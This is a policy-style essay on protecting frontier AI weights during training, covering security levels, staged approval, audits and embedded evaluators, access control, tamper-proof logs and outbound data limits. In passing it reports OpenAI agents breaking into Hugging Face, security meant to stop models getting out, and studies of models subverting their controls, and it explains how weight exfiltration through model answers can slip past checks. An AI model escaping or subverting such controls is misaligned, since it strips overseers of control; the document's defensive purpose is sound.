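OpenAI had a surprise of this sort in the summer of 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August, it said that after a few days of tests on Astra, a model still in development, it couldn't rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. The company began to strengthen the encryption and other protection of the weights, and paused any work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

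Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that the model was Critical, and the company released the model two days later.

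OpenAI paused only partly because of the risk of theft. Its AI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and much of the new security was meant to keep models from getting out. The episode still shows that a developer can discover mid-development that its security is inadequate, and that it can stop. OpenAI was also still writing some of the new requirements in the weeks when it needed to meet them. It can't have installed in a month the isolated buildings and special hardware that RAND expected to take years.

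There is no good method for making these forecasts. Anthropic once required a sixfold safety margin between its models and the next threshold, but dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to support one. The thresholds also change. Anthropic first treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger security, then decided that the abilities it had in mind didn't justify stronger security. It has revised its definition of automated research twice since April 2026.

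Tests can also miss abilities that better tools or prompts would bring out. OpenAI therefore treats one round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. This is sensible for a finished model, but before training there is nothing to test and a reviewer can rule out very little. Applying the same rule then would mean requiring SL5 for every large run, so the reviewer has to work with probabilities instead.

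### Three ways to plan for an uncertain model

Suppose a developer is at SL3 and wants to start a six-month training run. Its forecasters estimate a 60% chance that the model will need SL3, a 30% chance that it will need SL4 and a 10% chance that it will need SL5. Building SL4 takes 18 months. All these numbers are invented.

The reviewer could plan for the most likely case, approve the run at SL3 and let it start at once. SL3 would then have a 40% chance of being too weak. If tests show this in month four and the developer starts building SL4 only then, SL4 is ready in month 22. The run ends in month six, so the finished model lacks adequate protection for at least 16 months.

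Alternatively, the reviewer could demand a level that is enough in 90% of cases. That is SL4, so the run starts 18 months late. The chance of too little protection falls to 10%, but there is a 60% chance that the model didn't need the extra security. The rule can also depend on differences too small for any forecaster to detect, such as the difference between a 10% and an 11% chance. If the forecasters change their numbers to 59%, 30% and 11%, SL4 covers only 89% of cases and the developer has to build SL5, which could take years longer.

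The third option is to approve the run in stages. The developer starts training at SL3 and building SL4 on the same day. It stops at agreed checkpoints, tests the model and continues only if SL3 is still enough. If it finds in month four that the model needs SL4, it has to wait 14 months until SL4 is ready. In the meantime it can encrypt the latest checkpoint, take it offline and divide the key among several people, which is much easier than guarding a model that researchers use every day.

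With perfect tests, there is a 60% chance of no delay, a 30% chance of a 14-month delay and a 10% chance of a longer one. The average delay is at least 5.6 months, compared with at least 18 for the second plan. The pause lasts as long as the protection takes to build, minus any head start and the time already spent on the run. If the developer had started on SL4 a year before the run, the pause would last 18 − 12 − 4 = 2 months.

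Real tests can miss the need for more security. If they detect it only 80% of the time, there is an 8% chance that the run continues with too little security. Even when the tests work, the dangerous ability may have appeared some weeks before the stop, in checkpoints that had only SL3 protection.

The timing of the stops therefore matters. METR suggests a light round of tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles. If a six-month run uses computing power at a steady rate, the last doubling takes up the second half of the run, so no tests fall between month three and month six. The most valuable checkpoints appear in that gap. METR also suggests tests when a model shows new abilities on benchmarks, but a reviewer could more simply add stops at months four and five.

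The reviewer and the developer also need to agree before the run which results would require stopping and who makes that decision, because leaving thousands of chips idle creates a strong incentive to interpret unclear results generously. OpenAI has moved some way towards approval in stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

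For most large runs, approval in stages looks like the best of the three options, provided the developer starts building the higher security level early. Otherwise, the agreement depends on the developer pausing for more than a year, which few developers would do.

### What takes longest to build

A single figure of 18 months hides big differences between the parts, which in RAND's estimates range from about a year to perhaps five.

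Secure buildings are among the slowest protections to put in place. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. He wants the US government to first study whether it could convert existing sites, then build small prototypes, and finally build full-scale data centres with private partners. He estimates that the last step would cost tens of billions of dollars.

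Hardware protections depend on chip makers' schedules. Nevo proposes that the government share some of its own anti-tampering technology, which it has been reluctant to release, and fund research to make new protections ready for use. Thorough staff screening could also be slow, because he thinks it may require changes to employment law, which a developer can't make itself. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for such changes.

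Nevo wants the country to have SL5 as an option, so that it can quickly protect a model that turns out to matter for national security. He doesn't ask developers to adopt it now. His prototypes would run models but not train them, and could be used in an emergency to protect models that prove critical after training. That would help protect the finished weights in the 10% case above, but not checkpoints during the run.

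The SL5 Task Force's preparations would help there, because they aim to let a developer reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. With them, a developer that discovered in month four that its model needed SL5 would have to pause for up to six months. Without them, it would have to pause for years or carry on with a model it couldn't protect. This seems to be the best argument for spending the money early, even for someone who thinks SL5 will probably be unnecessary.

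### Whether strict security is worth the cost

Strict security slows down research, including research that makes AI safer. OpenAI said that its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August a significant number of its jobs were still waiting to move to the new systems. Its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, which reduces the delay to that work. Much of the delay came from rebuilding systems while people needed them, and a developer can avoid some of it by building secure systems before the run.

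In response to the complaint about speed, Nevo says that preparing the tools for SL5 doesn't by itself slow anyone down. That is true, but using the tools afterwards would, because restricted software and isolated networks would make researchers' work harder.

Others object that strict security burdens the company that adopts it and leaves its rivals' models exposed. Google says its recommended levels will be of limited use unless the whole field applies them. Suppose, for illustration, that four companies have equally capable models, each with an independent 20% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that at least one is stolen is 59%. That falls only to 50% if one company cuts its own risk to 2%, but to 8% if all four do.

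The objection is therefore reasonable when several companies have similar models, but it fails when one company is well ahead, because a thief can't get the same abilities anywhere else. Anthropic's policy reflects this, since one of its two promises to delay applies when the company is in the lead. Nevo agrees that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it spends heavily on security and its competitors don't, and adds that companies would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft. He concludes that the government has to act. The same facts could equally justify a reviewer holding every developer to the same standard.

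The objection about open models is harder to answer. If anyone can download a model with the same abilities, securing this one's weights achieves little. METR's template, following the EU Code, drops the security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are public, and Google may lower its levels for similar reasons. Timing makes the problem worse. Suppose open models catch up eight months after a developer finishes its model. If the developer only starts building SL4 at that point, the work will end ten months after open models have caught up.

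But SL4 would also protect the next model and the one after that, so a reviewer should judge its cost against the whole series. Eight months is a long time for a criminal or a hostile state to have sole use of a dangerous ability. The comparison also has to be about the particular ability that makes the model dangerous. An open model may write code just as well but be much worse at designing a pathogen, in which case its release doesn't justify weaker security. Before training, the developer would have to forecast how capable both models will be, and it has an interest in predicting that the open one will be good.

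## Attestation, certification and audit as evidence

Once a reviewer has settled on a security level, the developer has to show that its protections will meet that level. It might offer a signed statement, a certificate, an auditor's report or the results of a penetration test in which the testers failed to get in. How strongly each supports the developer's claim depends mostly on how easily a developer with bad security could have produced it.

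Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a developer's security is good. If 95% of well-protected developers would sign a statement saying so, and so would 80% of badly protected ones, the signature raises the reviewer's confidence only to 54%. Evidence that just 20% of the badly protected ones could produce would raise it to 83%. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the comparison explains why reviewers usually rank the evidence in this order, from weakest to strongest:

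| Evidence | Who chooses the scope | What outsiders see | What a pass means | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The developer | The statement | Someone at the company vouches for the claim | The signer may be wrong or have a reason to exaggerate |
| Certification | The developer, within the standard's rules | Documents and sample records for the systems in scope | Those systems met the standard | The weights may be on other systems |
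| Independent audit | The auditor and the developer together | Whatever the agreement allows | The auditor reached a conclusion with some level of confidence | The auditor may depend on the developer or miss part of the company |
| Authorised attack | The testers and the developer together | Live systems | This team failed this time | Real attackers have more time and fewer rules |

### What a developer's own word is worth

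A self-attestation costs almost nothing and is ready in a day. It still has some value, because a senior person who has to sign it may first ask the engineers whether it is true.

An attestation's value as evidence depends heavily on how specific its wording is. The statement "We protect our weights in line with industry best practice" is nearly impossible to disprove. A reviewer can check "On 1 March, only the 43 accounts on this list could read a checkpoint" in an afternoon, and a developer that doesn't know who has access can't honestly sign it.

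The US Defense Department, now called the Department of War, has relied widely on contractors' assessments of their own security. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must follow SP 800-171, a NIST standard with 110 requirements. They score themselves, starting at 110 and subtracting one, three or five points for each requirement they don't meet. According to Tevora's *CMMC Compliance Deadlines in 2026*, contractors in earlier years had to submit a score, but it didn't have to be perfect. Nobody outside the company checked most of these scores, and companies had a reason to inflate them because they wanted the contracts.

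The department's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Most contractors at Level 2 would need an assessment by an accredited outside firm every three years. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) reported that the department expected 37% of its suppliers to need Level 2 and only 2% to be able to assess themselves. The first phase began in November 2025 with self-assessments, which contractors upload to a government database, and outside assessments were due to follow a year later (Purdue MEP, *Understanding the CMMC Phase-In Plan*).

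The scoring rules partly avoid the problem with averages. A contractor can pass conditionally with at least 88 points if, with few exceptions, it is missing only one-point requirements. Missing 20 of these leaves a score of 90, which may qualify, whereas missing a single five-point requirement rules out a conditional pass despite a score of 105. A contractor that passes conditionally has 180 days to close the gaps, according to SecurityMetrics' *CMMC Basics*. That may be reasonable for a parts supplier, but a six-month training run could be over before the deadline.

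The department suspended the outside assessments on 13 July 2026, four months before they were due to begin. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs", which it said were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The underlying memo, quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, also cited "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity". Officials had to remove the requirement from existing contracts as well as new ones, according to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog. For now the department relies on self-assessments again, plus some assessments by government staff.

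The suspension is contested. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that over half of the respondents to the department's request for comments supported it, but the respondents were contractors, who would have had to pay for the assessments. Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

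The complaint about cost is weaker for AI. CMMC would have covered tens of thousands of companies, many of them small, whereas only a few companies train the most capable models, and a single run can cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. The shortage of assessors is still a problem, because the US government couldn't find enough people to check a fairly ordinary list of 110 requirements, and far fewer people know how to judge defences against an intelligence service.

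### What a certificate covers

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that AI developers typically list ISO and SOC 2 certifications on their websites, but found little evidence that outside checks extend to the whole company or to its safety framework. Even a genuine certificate can provide no evidence about the security of the weights.

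SOC 2 is a report by an accounting firm on how a company protects a particular system. The company describes the system and the accountants test its controls. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. To test this, the accountants might pick 25 people who left the company and check how quickly each lost access. A Type II report is much better evidence, but the accountants can list several failures in it and still give a favourable overall opinion. The reviewer should therefore ask for the full text.

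The reviewer should also check which systems the report covers. Suppose a developer has a clean Type II report on its chat service but trains its models on a cluster rented from a cloud company. The report may leave out the cluster because customers don't use it directly. Even if the cluster is included, SOC 2 allows the report to exclude the cloud company's own controls, such as the locks on the building and the checks on the people who replace broken drives.

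ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited body certifies that a company identifies its security risks, decides what to do about them and follows through. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller checks every year. The company chooses which parts of the business to include and can leave out controls on the standard's list if it explains why. In principle, a company could document theft by a foreign state as a risk it accepts and still be certified.

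FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving the cloud services its agencies use. It draws on SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that the SL5 Task Force built on, and its requirements get stricter as the government's data gets more sensitive. But the approval covers only what is inside a boundary around the service, so a developer could get its government chatbot approved while training its next model on a different network. The programme is also designed to protect the government's data, and the developer's weights may be worth far more to a thief than that data.

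None of these schemes grades a company by which attackers it could stop. An assessor can pass a company for encrypting its files and reviewing its access lists without asking whether a hundred-person intelligence operation would get past its defenses.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a boundary mismatch, in which a company may have a well-built public service but leave its training infrastructure, weight storage or internal code comparatively exposed. They note that thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two leading developers. A reviewer who receives a certificate should therefore ask the developer to mark on a diagram which systems the certificate covers and where every checkpoint will go. If the checkpoints are outside the covered systems, the certificate is at most weak evidence that the company takes security seriously.

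### How much an audit can establish

An auditor can follow the evidence beyond a boundary that the developer drew, if the developer has agreed to that. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far an audit went and how much confidence it justifies:

| Level | Time | Access | What the audit can catch | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, a few internal documents, the company's written statements | Some mistakes about one system | Yes |
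| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, records of computing use and past incidents, interviews with staff | Mistakes across more of the company, but probably not fraud | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to the inner workings, more continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything of concern | Subtler mistakes and some deliberate deception | Not yet |
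| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full picture of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Any deception large enough to matter | Not yet |

The AALs grade the audit and RAND's security levels grade the protection, so an audit with a high AAL might conclude with high confidence that a developer's security is poor. A reviewer needs both grades, because an SL3 rating from an AAL-2 audit is much stronger evidence than the developer's own claim to meet SL3.

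Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 is close to useless for assessing weight security before a training run, because the auditor spends most of the time testing a model, which doesn't exist yet. For much of what concerns the organisation, the auditor relies on the company's written statements, so the reviewer is still relying on self-attestation.

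AAL-2 is more promising. An auditor who sees how the developer uses its computing power can compare those records with its list of training sites. If 2,000 chips are running at a site that isn't on the list, that site may also hold checkpoints. The auditor can also ask storage engineers, without their managers present, where they actually keep copies. But this takes months, so the developer has to invite the auditor well before the run. A developer that set out to deceive the auditor would probably still succeed at AAL-2.

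Cost is the most common objection to audits, but it is a weaker objection to security audits than to other kinds. Gomez and colleagues compared audits of models, of company governance, and of the systems around models, which include weight protection and access controls. They rated the cost of auditing these systems as medium, partly because ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills. Audits of models cost more and delay releases.

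A more serious objection is that auditors may be too close to the companies they audit. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit, METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes.

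The last point seems the strongest, because it applies to any auditor that a developer invites. Government inspectors, such as those who visit laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, don't need an invitation. But Gyges doesn't show that METR has softened a finding. An auditor with close ties to a company may also hear things a stranger wouldn't.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit work and the industry, and use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm. They also want an official body to supervise auditors, and an urgent search for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations would benefit if audits became routine, but the proposed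 safeguards would also restrict them.

The shortage of auditors can't be fixed quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists from several organisations. This would help with a broad audit, but it wouldn't increase the number of people who understand state attacks, many of whom already work for governments. A government agency may be the only reviewer that could assess SL4 or SL5 properly.

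### Internal auditors

Internal auditors can do some of the necessary checking. They are employees or contractors who examine the company's controls and report to its board rather than to the managers whose work they check. Banks and listed companies have had them for decades. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, and Gomez and colleagues suggest that internal auditors could do this.

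Internal auditors can see more than most outsiders, with less risk of a leak. But they work for the company they audit, so Gomez and colleagues favour a team with an internal chief auditor and outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues also report that major models were coming out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a company that audits its weight security once a year would release about three models between audits.

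Internal auditors' past reports can be useful to a reviewer even if the auditors' independence is doubtful, because they will have written those reports for the board before the reviewer was involved. If the same problem with leftover checkpoints appears in three reports in a row, the developer probably won't fix it in time for the next run.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators see in 2026

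In autumn 2026, the two companies gave outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their reports. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

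The arrangement might cover weight security. In the September essay announcing the plan, which Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said the evaluators' role includes verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments". Protecting the weights is one of Anthropic's commitments, but the description doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine where the company stores its checkpoints.

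The first results also show that a right to publish conclusions can leave out the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which matters for choosing a security level but isn't evidence about security. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. A report on weight security would probably need even heavier redactions, since a detailed account of the weaknesses would help thieves.

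OpenAI announced narrower agreements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, who will examine the alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
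- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and it has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.

None of the four has weight security as its announced subject. Apollo Research and METR get access to training checkpoints, but only to study the models. Someone who spends four months with checkpoints may notice that they are easy to copy, but only by chance.

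Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the agreements fell short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce likewise says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they may see anything more. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

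Two of the terms would cause problems if a security reviewer adopted them. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a model that is still in training is always internal. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer mentioned that everyone keeps spare checkpoints on a shared drive and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. A security reviewer would therefore want the right to inspect the drive.

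### What a failed break-in proves

In an authorised attack, often called red-teaming, the developer allows specialists to try to steal the weights. It is the only evidence in the table that directly tests whether an attacker would fail, which is the criterion RAND uses to define its security levels. It can also reveal problems that checklists omit.

A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. Suppose again that the reviewer starts with a 50% chance that the security is good, and that the testers would break into a badly protected system 60% of the time and a well-protected one 5% of the time. A break-in lowers the chance that the security is good to about 8%, while a failed attempt raises it only to 70%. A second failure would raise it to 85%, provided the second team doesn't just repeat the first team's methods.

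This assumes that the reviewer hears about every test. If a badly protected developer pays for four independent tests, there is an 87% chance that at least one fails to break in (1 − 0.6^4). If the developer shows the reviewer only that one, the result is hardly better evidence than a signed statement. The reviewer should ask for the results of every test in the last two years, including any the developer stopped early, and preferably choose the next testing team.

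The test also has to resemble the expected attack. Five specialists who work for six weeks put in 30 person-weeks. RAND's OC4 attacker, with 100 people and a year, puts in 5,200, or about 170 times as many. Under RAND's benchmark for SL3, testers get source code and working logins, which makes up for some of the difference. But the rules normally forbid testers to bribe engineers, threaten their families or tamper with a supplier's hardware, and a state might do all three. If a good team fails to reach the weights, that is decent evidence that the developer meets SL3, but much weaker evidence that it meets SL4.

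### Evidence for a cluster nobody has used

All these methods work best on a system that has been running for a while. If the developer has only just finished building the cluster before training, it can supply design evidence, such as network diagrams, settings and contracts, that the controls should work, but no operating evidence that they have worked for months with real staff under pressure.

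The developer could get a SOC 2 Type I report on the new cluster before the run. A Type II report takes longer because it must cover at least a few months of operation, and the accountants then have to write it. If that period starts on the first day of a six-month run and lasts three months, the report arrives in month four at the earliest, when some of the most valuable checkpoints are already on the servers.

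A reviewer can assess most of a developer's security before a training run by combining three kinds of evidence. Suppose a developer plans to start a six-month run in March, in a new building with new storage and a new hardware limit on outgoing data. The engineers, the security team and the procedure for granting access are the same as in last year's run.

The reviewer first uses records from last year to judge the parts that haven't changed. The reviewer picks 30 people at random from a complete list of those who left or changed jobs during that run, and finds that all 30 lost access within a day. If the procedure failed one time in 20, a sample of 30 would still show no failures about 21% of the time. If it failed one time in ten, the chance would be about 4%. So the procedure probably works at least nine times in ten, which may be fine for people with limited access but not nearly good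 enough for the few who can copy the weights. The same records can show how long the security team took to respond to alarms, but they don't cover the new storage.

The reviewer asks for a rehearsal in February. The developer fills a terabyte file, the size of a real checkpoint, with random numbers and runs the training software for a few days under the access rules it plans to use in March. Testers try to steal the file. Someone also deliberately crashes the system, and the reviewer then searches for extra copies that engineers made while investigating the crash. If the testers succeed, no real weights are lost and the developer still has time to fix the problem. But the engineers may behave differently than they would in the real run, because they know it's a rehearsal and haven't yet spent three months with a restricted tool that slows them down.

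The reviewer therefore returns after the run starts, perhaps in week four, when the checkpoints are still much less valuable than they will be. This check can be short. The reviewer compares the current accounts, copies and settings with the approved list, and looks at every exception granted since. If 12 people could read the weights in February and 31 can in April, the reviewer asks why. Before the run, the developer should agree to pause training if it can't give a good answer within, say, a week.

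Even that check goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings list the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Here, the approval might lapse if the developer copies checkpoints to another site, gives a new team access or turns off the limit on outgoing data. The reviewer won't be on site to see such changes, so the cluster should report them automatically, through a system that the engineers working on the training run can't switch off.

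## Checking who and what can reach the weights

A reviewer has to know where the weights will be before judging who could steal them. During a run, thousands of chips hold pieces of the weights in memory, the training software saves checkpoints, and people load those checkpoints to test or improve the model. Different people and programs have access at each stage, so the reviewer needs different evidence for each one.

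| Stage | Where the weights are | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Training | In the chips' memory, and in each checkpoint as the software writes it | The settings that control where checkpoints go, and the names of everyone who can change them |
| Storage | In the main store and its backups | An inventory of copies, the accounts that can read them, and records of deletions |
| Evaluation | On the machines that run the tests | Proof that testers get only the model's answers, and a record of each loaded copy's deletion |
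| Research | On machines where staff retrain or debug the model | The approved ways of working with the weights, and every exception |
| Use | On every server that answers staff or customers | The number and location of the servers, and measurements of the data leaving them |

### Finding every copy

A developer can only protect the copies it knows about. At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers will make untracked copies, as long as the developer blocks insecure ones or regularly searches for them. SL3 prohibits untracked copies. Some developers were far from meeting the SL3 rule in May 2025, when Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force said in a talk (*Security*, Thiergart, 2025) that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops.

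The reviewer can check the developer's inventory of checkpoints against the amount of storage in use. Suppose a run saves a two-terabyte checkpoint every day, and the developer says it keeps the latest seven and six older ones, each in two places. Those copies should take up 52 terabytes. If the storage systems show 90 terabytes of checkpoint data, 38 terabytes are unaccounted for, enough for 19 more copies. The extra data may be harmless debugging files, but someone has to check what it is.

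If the developer encrypts each checkpoint with its own key, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy of the checkpoint useless, including any that the inventory missed. The reviewer should therefore ask for records of destroyed keys as well as deleted files.

### Who can open a checkpoint

The reviewer should take the list of accounts from the system that grants access, because a manager's list will probably leave out programs such as backup services and debugging tools, which often have their own accounts. An AI agent may also work with an engineer's permissions. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

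Two-person approval prevents anyone from acting alone to copy the weights or change the software that guards them. In one strong version, each person holds part of an encryption key, and neither part works without the other. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, to approve each full copy. SL4 also requires at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the software that guards the weights and approving it, so that others have time to object.

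Nevo's example of employees who are each 98% trustworthy shows how much two-person approval can help. If any one of ten people could leak the weights alone, the chance of a leak is about 18%. If a leak takes two people, the chance that at least two of the ten are willing is only 1.6%. A developer with two-person approval still needs a short access list, because with 50 people that chance rises to 26%, which is worse than letting each of ten people act alone.

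These figures hold only if people decide independently and nobody approves a request without reading it. The reviewer can test the second condition. If colleagues approved 2,000 requests last year, refused none and typically took eight seconds over each, they probably weren't reading them. NIST's guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues reprint, suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. It also advises organisations to consider the risks of waiting for a second person in an emergency. Most developers will want some way around the rule for emergencies, and the reviewer should count how often they use it.

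### Letting researchers work without copying

Researchers need to do many things with a model, but most researchers don't need the weights file. RAND suggests that the security team approve a small set of functions for them to use. To retrain the model, for example, a researcher could send in data, get back the output of the last layer, and then send in corrections, all without seeing the weights. The security team has to check that nobody could extract the weights by using the functions repeatedly, which is much harder than checking that no function copies the file.

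Researchers whose work doesn't fit into a fixed set of functions can use the output-limited server from the SL3 benchmark, or a room with no network connection and no personal devices. RAND considers the room promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to scale up. Before the run, the reviewer can ask which of these arrangements each research team will use, because a team that can't answer will probably ask for an exception after the run starts.

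### Logs that administrators can't change

A log of who opened each checkpoint is little use if a thief can edit it. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires logs that people can add to but not edit. At SL4, hardware enforces this, for example with a data diode that sends every entry to a separate network and lets nothing back through to alter the record.

The reviewer can test the protected access log in an afternoon. An employee opens a dummy checkpoint at an agreed time, and an entry should appear in the log within minutes. The administrator with the broadest permissions then tries to delete the entry, which should still be there the next day.

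Someone also has to notice suspicious entries. At SL4, every communication with the weight store has to match a known, legitimate kind of activity, and anything else sets off an alert. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods used on ordinary company networks may not handle the volume of data in AI work. The reviewer should therefore ask what share of the traffic the developer monitors.

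RAND also suggests planting a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when anyone opens it, though many experts think such traps don't work.

### How long the weights would take to leave

The size of the weights helps the defender, because the time needed to steal them equals their size divided by the speed at which data can leave. A thief would need about 33 minutes to copy out a two-terabyte model at one gigabyte a second, but about 23 days at one megabyte a second.

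| Limit on all outgoing data | Whole file (2 TB) | A tenth of it (200 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 5% of the file a year (about 3 kilobytes a second) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the file a year (about 0.6 kilobytes a second) | 100 years | 10 years |

RAND's example limit for SL4 is 5% a year, covering every connection. The 1% figure is its example for SL3 and covers only one way of working with the weights. The last column is safer for planning because a thief might need only a tenth of the data. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to four already shrinks the file by three quarters.

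The right limit also depends on how fast the security team can notice and stop a leak. If the team needs ten days and the reviewer will accept a loss of at most 20 gigabytes, or 1% of the file, the limit has to be 20 gigabytes divided by ten days, or about 23 kilobytes a second. If the team needs only one day, the limit can be ten times higher.

The limit has to apply to the total across all accounts. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might get a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to take a one-terabyte model, but all 50 together could take 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model. RAND's own example for the total was less than 1%. A thief who took over many accounts could exceed that total without exceeding any single quota.

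To check the limit on outbound data, the reviewer can ask the developer to send out a ten-gigabyte file of random numbers. If the limit is one megabyte a second, this should take nearly three hours. The reviewer should also find out who can raise the limit, and whether they could do it by changing a setting or would have to replace a cable.

### What the limit can't protect, and who it gets in the way of

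A limit on outgoing data works only if the weights are much bigger than anything that legitimately has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues say that a developer needs other controls if they aren't. Such a limit may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

A limit on outbound data doesn't protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes, so it would get through any practical limit almost instantly, and the developer has to protect it separately in dedicated hardware. The limit doesn't protect the training recipe either.

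During training, the limit can be very tight because the model has no customers yet, but it will annoy people. If a test produces 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, at roughly four bytes a token, the answers total 800 megabytes. Sending them out would take 13 minutes at one megabyte a second, but just over three days at three kilobytes a second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the protected area and sending out only what people need. If the developer grades the answers there, the scores might total less than a megabyte and take about five minutes to send at the slower rate. Researchers who want to read the answers have to go to the protected area or wait.

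Monitoring outgoing traffic for stolen weights gets much harder once the developer starts selling access to the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a one-terabyte model whose servers send out about a terabyte of data every day. A thief who controlled the servers might be able to take the whole model in a day without exceeding the normal amount of traffic.

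One defence against smuggling weights out in a model's answers is to run the same prompts again on a separate, trusted server and compare the answers. Honest servers sometimes give slightly different answers because of rounding, so the check must allow some mismatch. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, it left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for theft, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200. The models tested were much smaller than those a reviewer would worry about most. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) improved the way such checks combine weak evidence from many answers. They concluded that checking can limit this channel but not close it, and they expect it to slow the theft of whole models while leaving small secrets exposed.

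A reviewer who approves a training run should not assume that the limit will still apply when the model goes on sale. If the developer plans to raise the limit at that point, the reviewer should state in the approval what will replace it.

### Isolated networks and protected chips

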